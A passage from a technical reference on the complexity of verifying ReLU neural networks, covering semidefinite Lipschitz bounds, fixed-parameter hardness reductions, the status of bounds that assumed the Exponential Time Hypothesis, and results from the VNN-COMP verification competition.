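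In 2022, Wang and colleagues adapted this relaxation to the pattern bound, where each yₖ is 0 or 1, by adding one variable to rescale the values to −1 and 1. This gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant under the maximum norm that can be computed in polynomial time and is at most K times the pattern bound. They also showed that Raghunathan and colleagues' program for one hidden layer, which had been introduced as a heuristic, is essentially the same and so has the same, previously unnoticed guarantee.

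The guarantee also applies to the true Lipschitz constant when the pattern bound is exact, as it is when all the output weights are positive. If such a network has no constant terms, its largest output over inputs between −1 and 1 equals the pattern bound, so the relaxation also gives a fast bound on this maximum, accurate to within a factor of 1.783.

Lowering that factor below K is NP-hard. Raghavendra and Steurer proved this for the infinity-to-1 norm in 2009, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, and OpenAI's proof of the conjecture removes that assumption. The result also applies to networks that compute a sum of terms |aₖ·x|, because their largest output on this box is the infinity-to-1 norm of the matrix with columns aₖ.

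Under Euclidean distance, the corresponding factor is √(π/2), or about 1.25. Briët, Regev and Saket showed in 2017, without using the conjecture, that this factor is optimal too. For L_p distances with p strictly between 1 and 2, Wang and colleagues cite results that rule out any constant factor for the related matrix norms.

The relaxations make typical errors on the ring network from the previous section, which has an input for each edge. The network's true constant is 4 under the maximum norm and 2 under Euclidean distance, while the relaxations give 4.76 and 2.13.

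Wang and colleagues tested their program, GeoLIP, on the digit classifiers described earlier, and compared it with LiPopt, an earlier tool based on polynomial optimization:

| Hidden units | Steepest sampled slope | GeoLIP | LiPopt | GeoLIP time | LiPopt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 22 s | 1,572 s |
| 256 | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 71 s | 2,690 s |
| 7 layers of 64 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | over 20 hours | 330 s | over 20 hours |

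With 16 units, where the sampled slope matches the pattern bound, GeoLIP's bound is less than 6% too high. With 256 units it is at most 38% too high, well within the guaranteed 78%. The deep network has no such guarantee. Its bound is more than seven times the steepest slope anyone found, and the true constant lies between the two.

LiPopt can in principle tighten its bound with higher-degree polynomials, but the computation time rises very quickly. For a network with eight hidden units, going from degree 2 to degree 3 would have taken at least 200 hours.

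### Making semidefinite bounds affordable

A semidefinite program for a network needs a matrix with a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit. With 784 inputs and 256 hidden units, the matrix has about a million entries. With 65,000 hidden units, it has more than four billion and needs about 34 gigabytes just to store. The solving time of standard methods grows even faster than the size of the matrix.

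*SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids the large matrix. It uses a semidefinite argument to derive better linear inequalities for a whole layer, then passes them through the network by ordinary bound propagation. It addresses a weakness of bound propagation that arises when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball. Methods that treat units one at a time in effect replace the ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball, so with 10,000 dimensions the verifier must allow for changes up to 100 times as large as the ball permits.

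For a network with a single unit and a ball centered at zero, the *SDP-CROWN* bound can be up to √n times tighter than ordinary bound propagation. In experiments with Euclidean perturbations, *SDP-CROWN* consistently outperformed earlier verifiers, including on models with more than 2 million parameters and 65,000 units, which are too large for the traditional linear and semidefinite programs. If the allowed inputs already form a box, ordinary bound propagation does not lose this tightness at the input.

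## Restrictions that make exact verification tractable

Exact verification takes polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are both fixed. It is also manageable if the network has few ReLU units, or if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative. Limiting the number of ReLU units is more useful than limiting the number of inputs, because the exponential part of the running time is then a separate factor, such as 2^20, that doesn't grow with the rest of the problem. The number of inputs appears as an exponent on the network's width, and there are good reasons to think that no algorithm can remove it from the exponent completely.

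### Enumerating the linear regions

A ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, so solving one linear program per region can find the highest output. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that lists the regions one hidden layer at a time. For each region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and a linear formula for every pre-activation z in the next layer.

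1. Start with one region, the whole input space.
2. In each region, find the hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs) on which each unit of the next layer has z = 0.
3. List the cells into which the hyperplanes divide the space. Use a linear program to discard any cell that doesn't overlap the region or only touches its boundary.
4. Make each remaining overlap a new region. Replace each max(0, z) with z or 0, and work out the formulas for the following layer.
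5. Repeat from step 2 for each hidden layer.

For example, a ReLU network with one input and two hidden layers can compute max(0, 1 − |x|). The first layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which split the line at 0. The second layer has a single unit. Its value before the ReLU is 1 + x for x < 0 and 1 − x for x ≥ 0, so it adds splits at −1 and 1. From left to right, the outputs on the four resulting regions are 0, 1 + x, 1 − x and 0. The maximum output and the Lipschitz constant are therefore both 1.

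In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) cells, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For one hidden layer of 100 units, the limits are:

| Inputs | Regions, at most | Time at a million linear programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.005 seconds |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 79 seconds |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | about 7 months |

Each further layer can cut every existing region again, so the layers' limits on the number of regions multiply. With two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units can produce up to 5,051³ regions, or about 1.3 × 10^11. For d inputs and h hidden layers of width n, the algorithm takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

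The program can use the same list of regions to decide most of the properties in this reference, including output bounds, positivity, surjectivity for networks with one output, and whether the output is zero everywhere. To find the Lipschitz constant, it only has to compare the network's gradients on these regions.

Tractability depends on the dimension d of the set of allowed inputs, which can be much smaller than the network's number of input variables. For example, an engineer may want to know whether any change in brightness and contrast can make a network misclassify a particular image. The image may have 784 pixels, but each pixel's value is a linear function of the same two numbers, so d is 2.

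### Fixed-parameter tractability and the W-hierarchy

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·N^c, where N is the length of the input, f can be any function, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The running time of region enumeration does not have this form because d is in the exponent of n. Region enumeration only shows that verification with a fixed number of hidden layers is in the larger class XP, which contains problems that can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, with an exponent that may depend on k.

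Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. The task in Vertex Cover is to find k vertices that touch every edge. An algorithm can pick any untouched edge and branch on which of its two ends to choose, giving at most 2^k branches. The task in Clique is to find k vertices that are all joined to each other, and the obvious method is to try every set of k vertices. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and k = 10, Vertex Cover needs at most 1,024 branches, while Clique has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to try.

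Theorists believe that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, and they use the W-hierarchy to show that other problems are at least as hard. Its classes are defined by asking whether some choice of exactly k true inputs makes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output "true". A gate is large if it has more than two inputs. A problem is in W[t] if it translates into this question for circuits of limited depth with at most t large gates on any path from an input to the output. W[P] allows circuits without either limit. The translation may change k, but the new k can depend only on the old one, not on N.

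Clique is in W[1] because one large AND gate can check that every two chosen vertices are adjacent. Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to one of them, is in W[2]. Checking this needs a large OR gate for each vertex and a large AND gate to combine them.

If FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, then

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

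FPT is known to be strictly smaller than XP, so at least one inclusion in this chain is strict, and most theorists think all of them are. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], including Clique.

The cut reductions cannot show that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. They use one input per vertex, so the number of inputs grows with the graph. A proof of hardness for few inputs has to encode more in each input than which side of the cut a vertex is on.

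### The reduction from Multicolored Clique

Froese and colleagues reduce from Multicolored Clique, as in their proof about Lipschitz constants. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices have k colors contains k vertices, one of each color, that are all joined to each other. It is W[1]-hard with respect to k.

The network has one input for each color. Every vertex gets its own whole number, and setting a color's input to that number selects the vertex. Ten colors therefore need only ten inputs, however many vertices there are. The output is a sum of spikes, each made from three ReLU units:

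- For a vertex with number v, the spike depends on the input x for its color. It rises from 0 at x = v − 1/8 to 1 at x = v, and falls back to 0 at x = v + 1/8.
- For an edge between vertices with numbers v and w, the spike depends on the sum of the two colors' inputs. It reaches 1 when the sum is v + w and is 0 when the sum is at least 1/4 away from that.

The edge spikes use sums because a unit in the first hidden layer receives only a weighted sum of the inputs. Checking two inputs separately and then combining the results would take another layer. But different pairs can have the same sum. If two red vertices were numbered 1 and 2, and two green vertices 3 and 4, the spike for an edge between 1 and 4 would also appear at 2 and 3, because both pairs add up to 5.

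The proof avoids this by taking the numbers from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which all sums of two members are different. Starting from 1 and always choosing the next smallest number that keeps the sums different gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The nth number is at most of order n³, so the numbers have few digits even for large graphs.

Suppose the red vertices are 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The edges are 1–4, 2–8, 4–13, 8–21 and 2–21. The network then has three inputs and 33 hidden units.

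| Input (red, green, blue) | Vertex spikes | Edge spikes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8, 21) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (2, 8, 20.9) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Vertices 2, 8 and 21 form a clique, and the network reaches its maximum there. Vertices 1, 4 and 13 do not form a clique, because no edge connects 1 and 13.

At any input, at most one vertex spike per color and one edge spike per pair of colors can be non-zero. The output therefore never exceeds

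T = k + k(k − 1)/2.

The output equals T when the inputs select a clique. If the output exceeds T − 1 anywhere, every color and every pair of colors must contribute something to it. Each input is then within 1/8 of some vertex's number, so the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their vertices' numbers. The only edge spike that can be non-zero there is the one for an edge between those two vertices, so that edge must exist. The selected vertices therefore form a clique. If the graph has no such clique, the output never exceeds T − 1.

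Subtracting T − 1 from the output gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the clique exists. An algorithm that decided positivity in time f(d)·N^c would therefore be a fixed-parameter algorithm for Multicolored Clique, so none exists unless FPT = W[1]. The same holds for approximating the maximum over a box within some factor, because the maximum is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise.

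The constants in this network matter for surjectivity, since a network is surjective exactly when the version without constants outputs both positive and negative values. Froese and colleagues remove them by adding one more input, y. They multiply each constant in the hidden layer by y, and the output constant by |y|. When y is not 0, the new output is |y| times the old output at x/y, so it has the same sign. This holds for negative y too because every spike is symmetric. At y = 0 all the spikes cancel and the output is 0. With the dimension as the parameter, deciding surjectivity is therefore W[1]-hard too, and so is deciding whether one zonotope extends outside another. Kulmburg and Althoff's polynomial-time method for a fixed dimension thus probably can't be turned into a fixed-parameter algorithm.

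### How hardness grows with depth

Positivity is W[h]-hard for networks with h hidden layers. For two or more hidden layers, the proof is simpler than the one above because such networks can evaluate logical formulas directly. It reduces from the problem of deciding whether a formula with h alternating levels of AND and OR can be satisfied with exactly k true variables. The network has k inputs, each giving the index of one true variable, so (2, 5) means that variables 2 and 5 are true. The first hidden layer uses spikes to turn these indices into a value for each variable. Each later layer, including the output layer, evaluates one level of the formula. With values between 0 and 1, an OR is the sum of its parts, capped at 1. An AND of m parts is their sum minus (m − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

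When h is odd, the formulas contain only negated variables. Inputs between whole numbers make no variable true, so they would satisfy every negation. The proof therefore adds extra terms to the output to force the inputs to be close to k different whole numbers.

Some properties that are easy to verify for networks with one hidden layer become hard with two. The table shows how difficult each property is to verify as a function of the number of inputs. Each question is worded so that a short certificate can prove a "yes" answer.

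| Question | One hidden layer | h hidden layers, h ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output positive somewhere? | W[1]-hard | W[h]-hard |
| Is the single output surjective? | W[1]-hard | W[h]-hard |
| Is the Lipschitz constant at least L? | W[1]-hard | W[h]-hard |
| Do two inputs give the same outputs? | Fixed-parameter tractable, for a ReLU layer | W[h − 1]-hard |
| Is the output non-zero somewhere? | P | W[h − 1]-hard |
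| Does the function fail to be convex? | P | W[h − 1]-hard |

The last three rows are one level lower because their proofs add a layer on top of a network for positivity. For injectivity, this layer is the function h(x, t) from the injectivity section. The search in (d + 1)^d steps therefore probably has no counterpart for deeper networks. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is also W[h − 1]-hard when h is at least 2.

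Convexity is easy to check for a network with one hidden layer because kinks in different places can be checked separately. An algorithm can group the units whose kinks are in the same place and test whether each group makes the function bend upward. For example, 2·max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has slope 1 to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so it is convex despite its negative weight. For a network with two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network with one hidden layer could compute the same function is W[1]-hard.

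Limiting the number of inputs does not make verification tractable if the depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues show that positivity is NP-hard even for networks with one input. Their proof encodes several choices as the digits of one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and three of them must be true. The input 472 represents variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer has a steep step just below each of 100, 200, …, 900. At 472, four of these steps are 1 and the rest are 0, so their sum is the first digit. The network then subtracts 400, and the next layer computes the second digit using steps at 10, 20, …, 90. After one layer for each digit, the network evaluates the formula as before.

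With one input, positivity is also W[t]-hard for every t when the parameter is the number of hidden layers. Surjectivity is easy with one input at any depth, but NP-hard with two inputs and unlimited depth.

### Few ReLU units

A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n activation patterns, and checking each one takes one linear program. Exact verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs and layers. A network with 20 hidden units requires at most 1,048,576 linear programs. To check whether a layer with d inputs and m units is injective, Froese and colleagues (2024) give a bound of about 2^m or m^d cases, whichever is smaller.

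The count needs to include only units that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. If interval arithmetic shows that 280 of 300 units stay in the same state throughout a small box of inputs, the verifier can treat those units as linear and search only the on/off patterns of the other 20.

### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is non-negative, while the first layer's weights and all the constants can have either sign. Such a network computes a convex function, the maximum of several linear functions that each have a constant added. The linear program from the section on graph cuts can therefore find the minimum output of these networks at any depth.

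Maximizing an input-convex network over a box is still NP-hard, because these networks include cut networks with non-negative edge weights. But a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at one of the box's 2^d corners, where d is the number of inputs. Running the network at every corner therefore shows whether its output can exceed a given bound, however wide or deep the network is. With 10 inputs, this takes 1,024 runs, compared with up to 1.9 × 10^13 linear programs for a general network with a hundred hidden units.

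Froese and colleagues prove similar results for the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network. Under L₁ distance (the sum of the changes) it takes polynomial time to compute, and under L_∞ (the largest change) it is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d. Removing all the constants gives a function f₀ with the same Lipschitz constant, and f₀(x) is the largest value of a·x over all the gradients a of the network. This gives a simple method for each distance:

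- Under L₁, the constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. It is the highest value of f₀ at the 2d points that have a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.
- Under L_∞, the constant is the largest value of |a₁| + … + |a_d|. It is the highest value of f₀ at the 2^d points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

Froese and colleagues describe these methods as solving 2d and 2^d linear programs, but the optimum of each program is the value of f₀ at one point, so it is enough to run the network at that point. The ring network from the section on Lipschitz constants, which has one input for each edge, outputs 1 at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and 4 at (1, −1, 1, −1, 1). These values are its Lipschitz constants under the two distances.

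Computing the constant is harder under Euclidean distance (L₂). Three groups showed independently in 2026 that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d, even for one hidden layer with positive output weights. Approximating the constant takes much less computation. Froese and colleagues cite a randomized algorithm by Shenmaier (2018) that gets within a fraction ε of the true value in about (1 + 2/ε)^d steps, times a polynomial. For five inputs and an error of 10%, the exponential factor is about 4 million.

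Before analyzing a network that adds up terms |a·x|, one can shrink it. Such a network can have millions of terms, but a known polynomial-time algorithm finds another network of the same form with only on the order of d·log d/ε² terms. With high probability, the two networks' outputs differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε at every input.

### Bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent in the running time for positivity must grow without bound as the number of inputs increases, but it could grow slowly. For example, W[1]-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that takes n^10 steps for 100 inputs instead of n^100.

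Froese and colleagues ruled out such algorithms by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. Region enumeration would then be essentially optimal. Their argument relied on a known bound for finding cliques, whose proof is roughly this. The hypothesis implies that it takes exponential time to decide whether a graph's n vertices can be colored with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. If we divide the vertices into k blocks, we can make a new graph in which each vertex stands for a coloring of one block and edges join compatible colorings. A clique with one vertex from each block then gives a coloring of the whole original graph.

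For 60 vertices and 6 blocks, the new graph has at most 6 × 3^10 = 354,294 vertices. In general it has about 3^(n/k), ignoring a factor of k. An algorithm that found cliques of size k in N^√k steps on graphs with N vertices would therefore color the original graph in about 3^(n/√k) steps, which for large k is faster than the hypothesis allows.

OpenAI announced its disproof of the hypothesis on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released its own the same day. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Simpler disproofs soon followed, including the one that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

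The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the bounds that relied on it, but they may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about the hypothesis's consequences in general. Because the new algorithm solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows, the argument no longer rules out a fast algorithm for cliques. The new algorithm does not provide one, however, because the argument translates colorings into cliques, not cliques into colorings.

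| Claim | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Positivity has no algorithm with time f(d)·N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| For fixed depth, the exponent must grow in proportion to d | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Open |
| For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow in proportion to h | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Open |
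| Checking injectivity of a layer with m units and d inputs takes time exponential in m + d | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Open |

The W[1]-hardness proofs never used the hypothesis, but the hypothesis implied that FPT ≠ W[1], so there is now one less argument for believing this. The main remaining evidence is that no one has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique or any of the many problems equivalent to it. One of these problems is to decide whether a nondeterministic computer can accept its input within k steps, and there seems to be no way to do this without trying most of the possible choices.

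Molter shows that some of the earlier bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] alone, and adds seven new bounds for graphs and set systems, not for neural networks. The method describes a choice of clique in so few bits that a sufficiently fast algorithm for the target problem would yield a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique.

Others are looking for a new hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a proposal called the k × k Clique Hypothesis. It also cites a paper titled *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*, so a replacement based on cliques would need careful wording.

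OpenAI's algorithm is compatible with a weaker version of the old hypothesis, in which 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1. The algorithm's exponent, n·log log n/√(log n), eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

### Why a faster SAT algorithm is not a faster verifier

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published the day after the announcement, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. The version with the best proven running time needs at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Both versions therefore try every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step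 Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method behind practical SAT solvers.

Even in theory, a verifier can benefit only if it can translate its problem into 3-SAT without adding many variables. The hardness proofs go the other way, translating 3-SAT into the verifier's problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that an encoding with about n log n variables already cancels the gain for a problem of size n. This is an obstacle for the graph problem behind layer injectivity, because the natural way to encode that the arcs across a cut contain no directed cycle is to record an order of the vertices, which takes about log₂ n bits per vertex.

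The increase is far larger for ordinary networks. Suppose a network has 784 inputs of 8 bits each and 100,000 weights. Trying every input takes 2^6272 runs. A translation into 3-SAT also needs variables for the intermediate results, because each clause can refer to only three bits. Even with eight variables per weight, that makes 800,000 variables. Leaving out the unknown constant, OpenAI's formula then gives an exponent of about 775,000, which is much worse than the 6,272 for trying every input.

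There is also evidence for exponential running times that does not depend on 3-SAT. The Subset Sum problem asks whether some of the whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ add up to a target t. Computational Complexity notes that the new algorithm gives no improvement for this problem, and that the best known methods still take about 2^(n/2) steps. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + 2 units can express it:

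f(x) = (|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½|) − |w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − t|.

On the unit box, f reaches n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and the selected numbers add up to t. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, f reaches 1.5 at (1, 1, 0). An exact verifier that ran in time subexponential in the number of hidden units would therefore be faster than every known algorithm for Subset Sum.

Cut networks with edge weights of 1 are an exception, and the new algorithm does help with them in theory. The largest output on the unit box is the size of the largest cut, so only inputs of 0 and 1 matter, and counting the edges across a cut takes a number of extra variables proportional to the number of edges. OpenAI's algorithm can therefore check an output bound in time less than exponential in the number of hidden units. But Szeider calculated that it would do no better than exhaustive search until the formula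 had about 2^131071 variables or clauses.

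## What worst-case hardness says about trained networks

Hardness theorems do not show whether the networks people train are hard to verify. Verifiers solve most of the problems researchers test them on, including some on networks with millions of parameters, but they fail on some much smaller networks.

### How a complete verifier works

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which combines a fast bound, usually a linear relaxation, with a search through cases. To prove that a network's output never exceeds t on a box of inputs, the program works as follows:

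1. Compute an upper bound on the output. If it is at most t, this case is closed.
2. Otherwise, look for an input with an output above t, for example by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that raises the output fastest. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If the search finds nothing, split the case in two. Either pick an undecided ReLU unit, whose z can still be positive or negative, and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, or cut the range of one input in half.
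4. Repeat from step 1 for both halves, until every case is closed.

Splitting on a unit tightens the bound because the relaxation of that unit becomes exact in both halves. Once every unit is fixed, the whole bound is exact, so the search must end. Splitting on inputs works well when the network has few inputs. Cutting each of five input ranges into eight pieces gives 32,768 boxes, but halving each of 784 pixel ranges once gives 2^784 boxes. Input splitting alone may also never finish if the largest output equals t.

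The cut network of the five-vertex ring never exceeds 4.2, but neither the linear bound of 5 nor the semidefinite bound of 4.52 is tight enough to prove it. Branch and bound can prove it by splitting on which end of each edge has the larger input. Suppose two neighboring edges run in the same direction, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃. Together they contribute x₁ − x₃, which is at most 1, so the bound drops from 5 to 4 and the case is closed. If they run in opposite directions, the bound stays at 5 and the search splits on the next edge. The directions can't alternate all the way around a ring of five, so every case closes. The search ends with 10 closed cases, compared with 32 possible combinations of directions.

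### Why the search can take exponential time

If we add up the outputs of k separate copies of the ring, the largest total is 4k, and the linear bound is 5k. To prove that the total never exceeds 4k + ½, the search has to lower the bound by at least k in every case. But s splits can lower it by at most s, because each unsplit edge can still contribute 1. Every closed case therefore lies at least k splits deep, so there are at least 2^k of them, regardless of the order in which the program makes the splits.

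With 40 rings, the network has 200 inputs and 400 hidden units, and the search has to cover more than a trillion cases. At a million cases per second, that takes about 13 days, while a network with 80 rings would take about 38 billion years.

The rings in this example share no inputs, so a verifier can check them separately, with 10 cases each. But the same problem arises in networks whose parts can't be separated. The relaxation is slightly too loose in many places, and each split tightens only one of them. Some verifiers therefore derive extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that tighten the bound in many cases at once. Others record which combinations of unit states they have already ruled out, as SAT solvers do. If P ≠ NP, no set of such techniques can verify every network in polynomial time.

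### Why it often does not

Many verification problems need little or no search. If the box of inputs is small, most units stay on or stay off throughout it, and the relaxation is exact for those units. If the network also satisfies the property by a wide margin, a loose bound is good enough. If the property is false, a counterexample is often easy to find.

The results of a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple give an idea of how common such problems are. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits. Konstantin Kaulen entered it as a baseline in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 46%, although it gave 14 wrong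 answers. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winning program, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Splitting is therefore needed mostly for proofs, as expected for a coNP problem.

### Results from VNN-COMP

α,β-CROWN, a program that combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound and cutting planes, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), followed by Vibecheck with 3,108, PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Vibecheck was a new program that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months by having the AI tool Claude Code write it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems instead of 24, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

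These are some of the problem sets from 2026:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
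| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, and some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change, but it failed on 77 of the 200 properties of vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The fraction of problems solved also depends on how people chose them. For example, the α,β-CROWN team removed vision transformer problems that a simple method could already verify and problems where an attack found a counterexample.

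Verification programs have become much faster on the aircraft networks. When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems in 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

The networks that encode these formulas are the kind used in hardness proofs, with one hidden layer and up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all 100 formulas. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Modern SAT solvers can easily solve random formulas with 100 variables, so even a contrived network has to be fairly large, or carefully chosen, before it is hard to verify in practice.

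Some verification problems remain unsolved even with a long time limit. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per problem. The classifiers had undergone certified training, which aims to make robustness easier to prove, but 2,994 of the problems (5%) still timed out, including 14% of those for one classifier.

### The distance to large language models

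The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The sizes of the leading closed models are not public.

GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, is closer to the sizes that verifiers can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether GPT-2's choice of next token stays the same under small changes to its input. The method certified 40% of cases at one size of change. It widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 produced some wrong certificates. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no wrong certificates in 150 tests on GPT-2, which is evidence that the method works but doesn't prove that each certificate is correct.

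Size is only part of the difficulty, since no one has an exact definition of a property such as "the answer is truthful".

### Do the hard networks depend on exact weights?

One objection to the hardness proofs is that their networks are contrived. In a cut network, for example, the two units for an edge have exactly opposite weights, and many kinks meet at the same point. Training almost never produces such exact coincidences. If the hardness depended on them, adding a little random noise to the weights would remove it.

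The simplex method for linear programming is a famous precedent. It takes exponential time on some specially built problems but is fast in practice. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that its expected running time becomes polynomial if one adds a little random noise to the numbers in any problem, even the worst one. This approach is called smoothed analysis.

In July 2026, Soltanalian showed that verification does not become easy in the same way. His proof uses a new reduction from 3-SAT, with four ReLU units for each clause. If a clause's literals have the values a, b and c, where each is an input x or 1 − x, its four units contribute

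⅔·(max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)) − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

| Values of a, b, c | First three units | Fourth unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1, 1, 0 | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅓ |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | −⅙ | −⅙ |

A true clause therefore adds exactly ⅓ and a false one adds nothing. Fractional inputs can't give a larger output, because moving an input away from 0 or 1 by a small δ lowers the output by δ/3 for every literal that uses it, and raises it by at most δ/3 for each of those literals that is in a false clause. So the largest output on the unit box is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once.

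A gap of one clause would be too small to withstand noise in every weight, so Soltanalian starts from another of Håstad's theorems. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish fully satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true at once. With m clauses, the largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. For 6,000 clauses, that is 2,000 or at most 1,800, so a threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of at least 100 on each side.

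He then adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and constant. The noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, while the original values lie between −1 and 1. The noisy values are also rounded so that the input stays finite. He adds up how far all these changes together could move the output at any point in the box. This total averages less than 0.009m, or 54 for 6,000 clauses, well within the margin of 100. Because it is a sum of many independent terms, it is rarely far from its average, so the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the smallest number the proof allows, that probability is more than 99.96%.

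If some exact verifier were fast on average on the noisy version of every network, one could solve 3-SAT by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier with a time limit. This would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Most theorists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit has at most three inputs.

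The proof works because the margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. Soltanalian illustrated this with copies of an eight-clause formula. His method could guarantee the answer at about the same noise level for 128 copies as for one when every copy contributed to the margin, but the tolerable noise fell by a factor of more than 100 when only one copy did.

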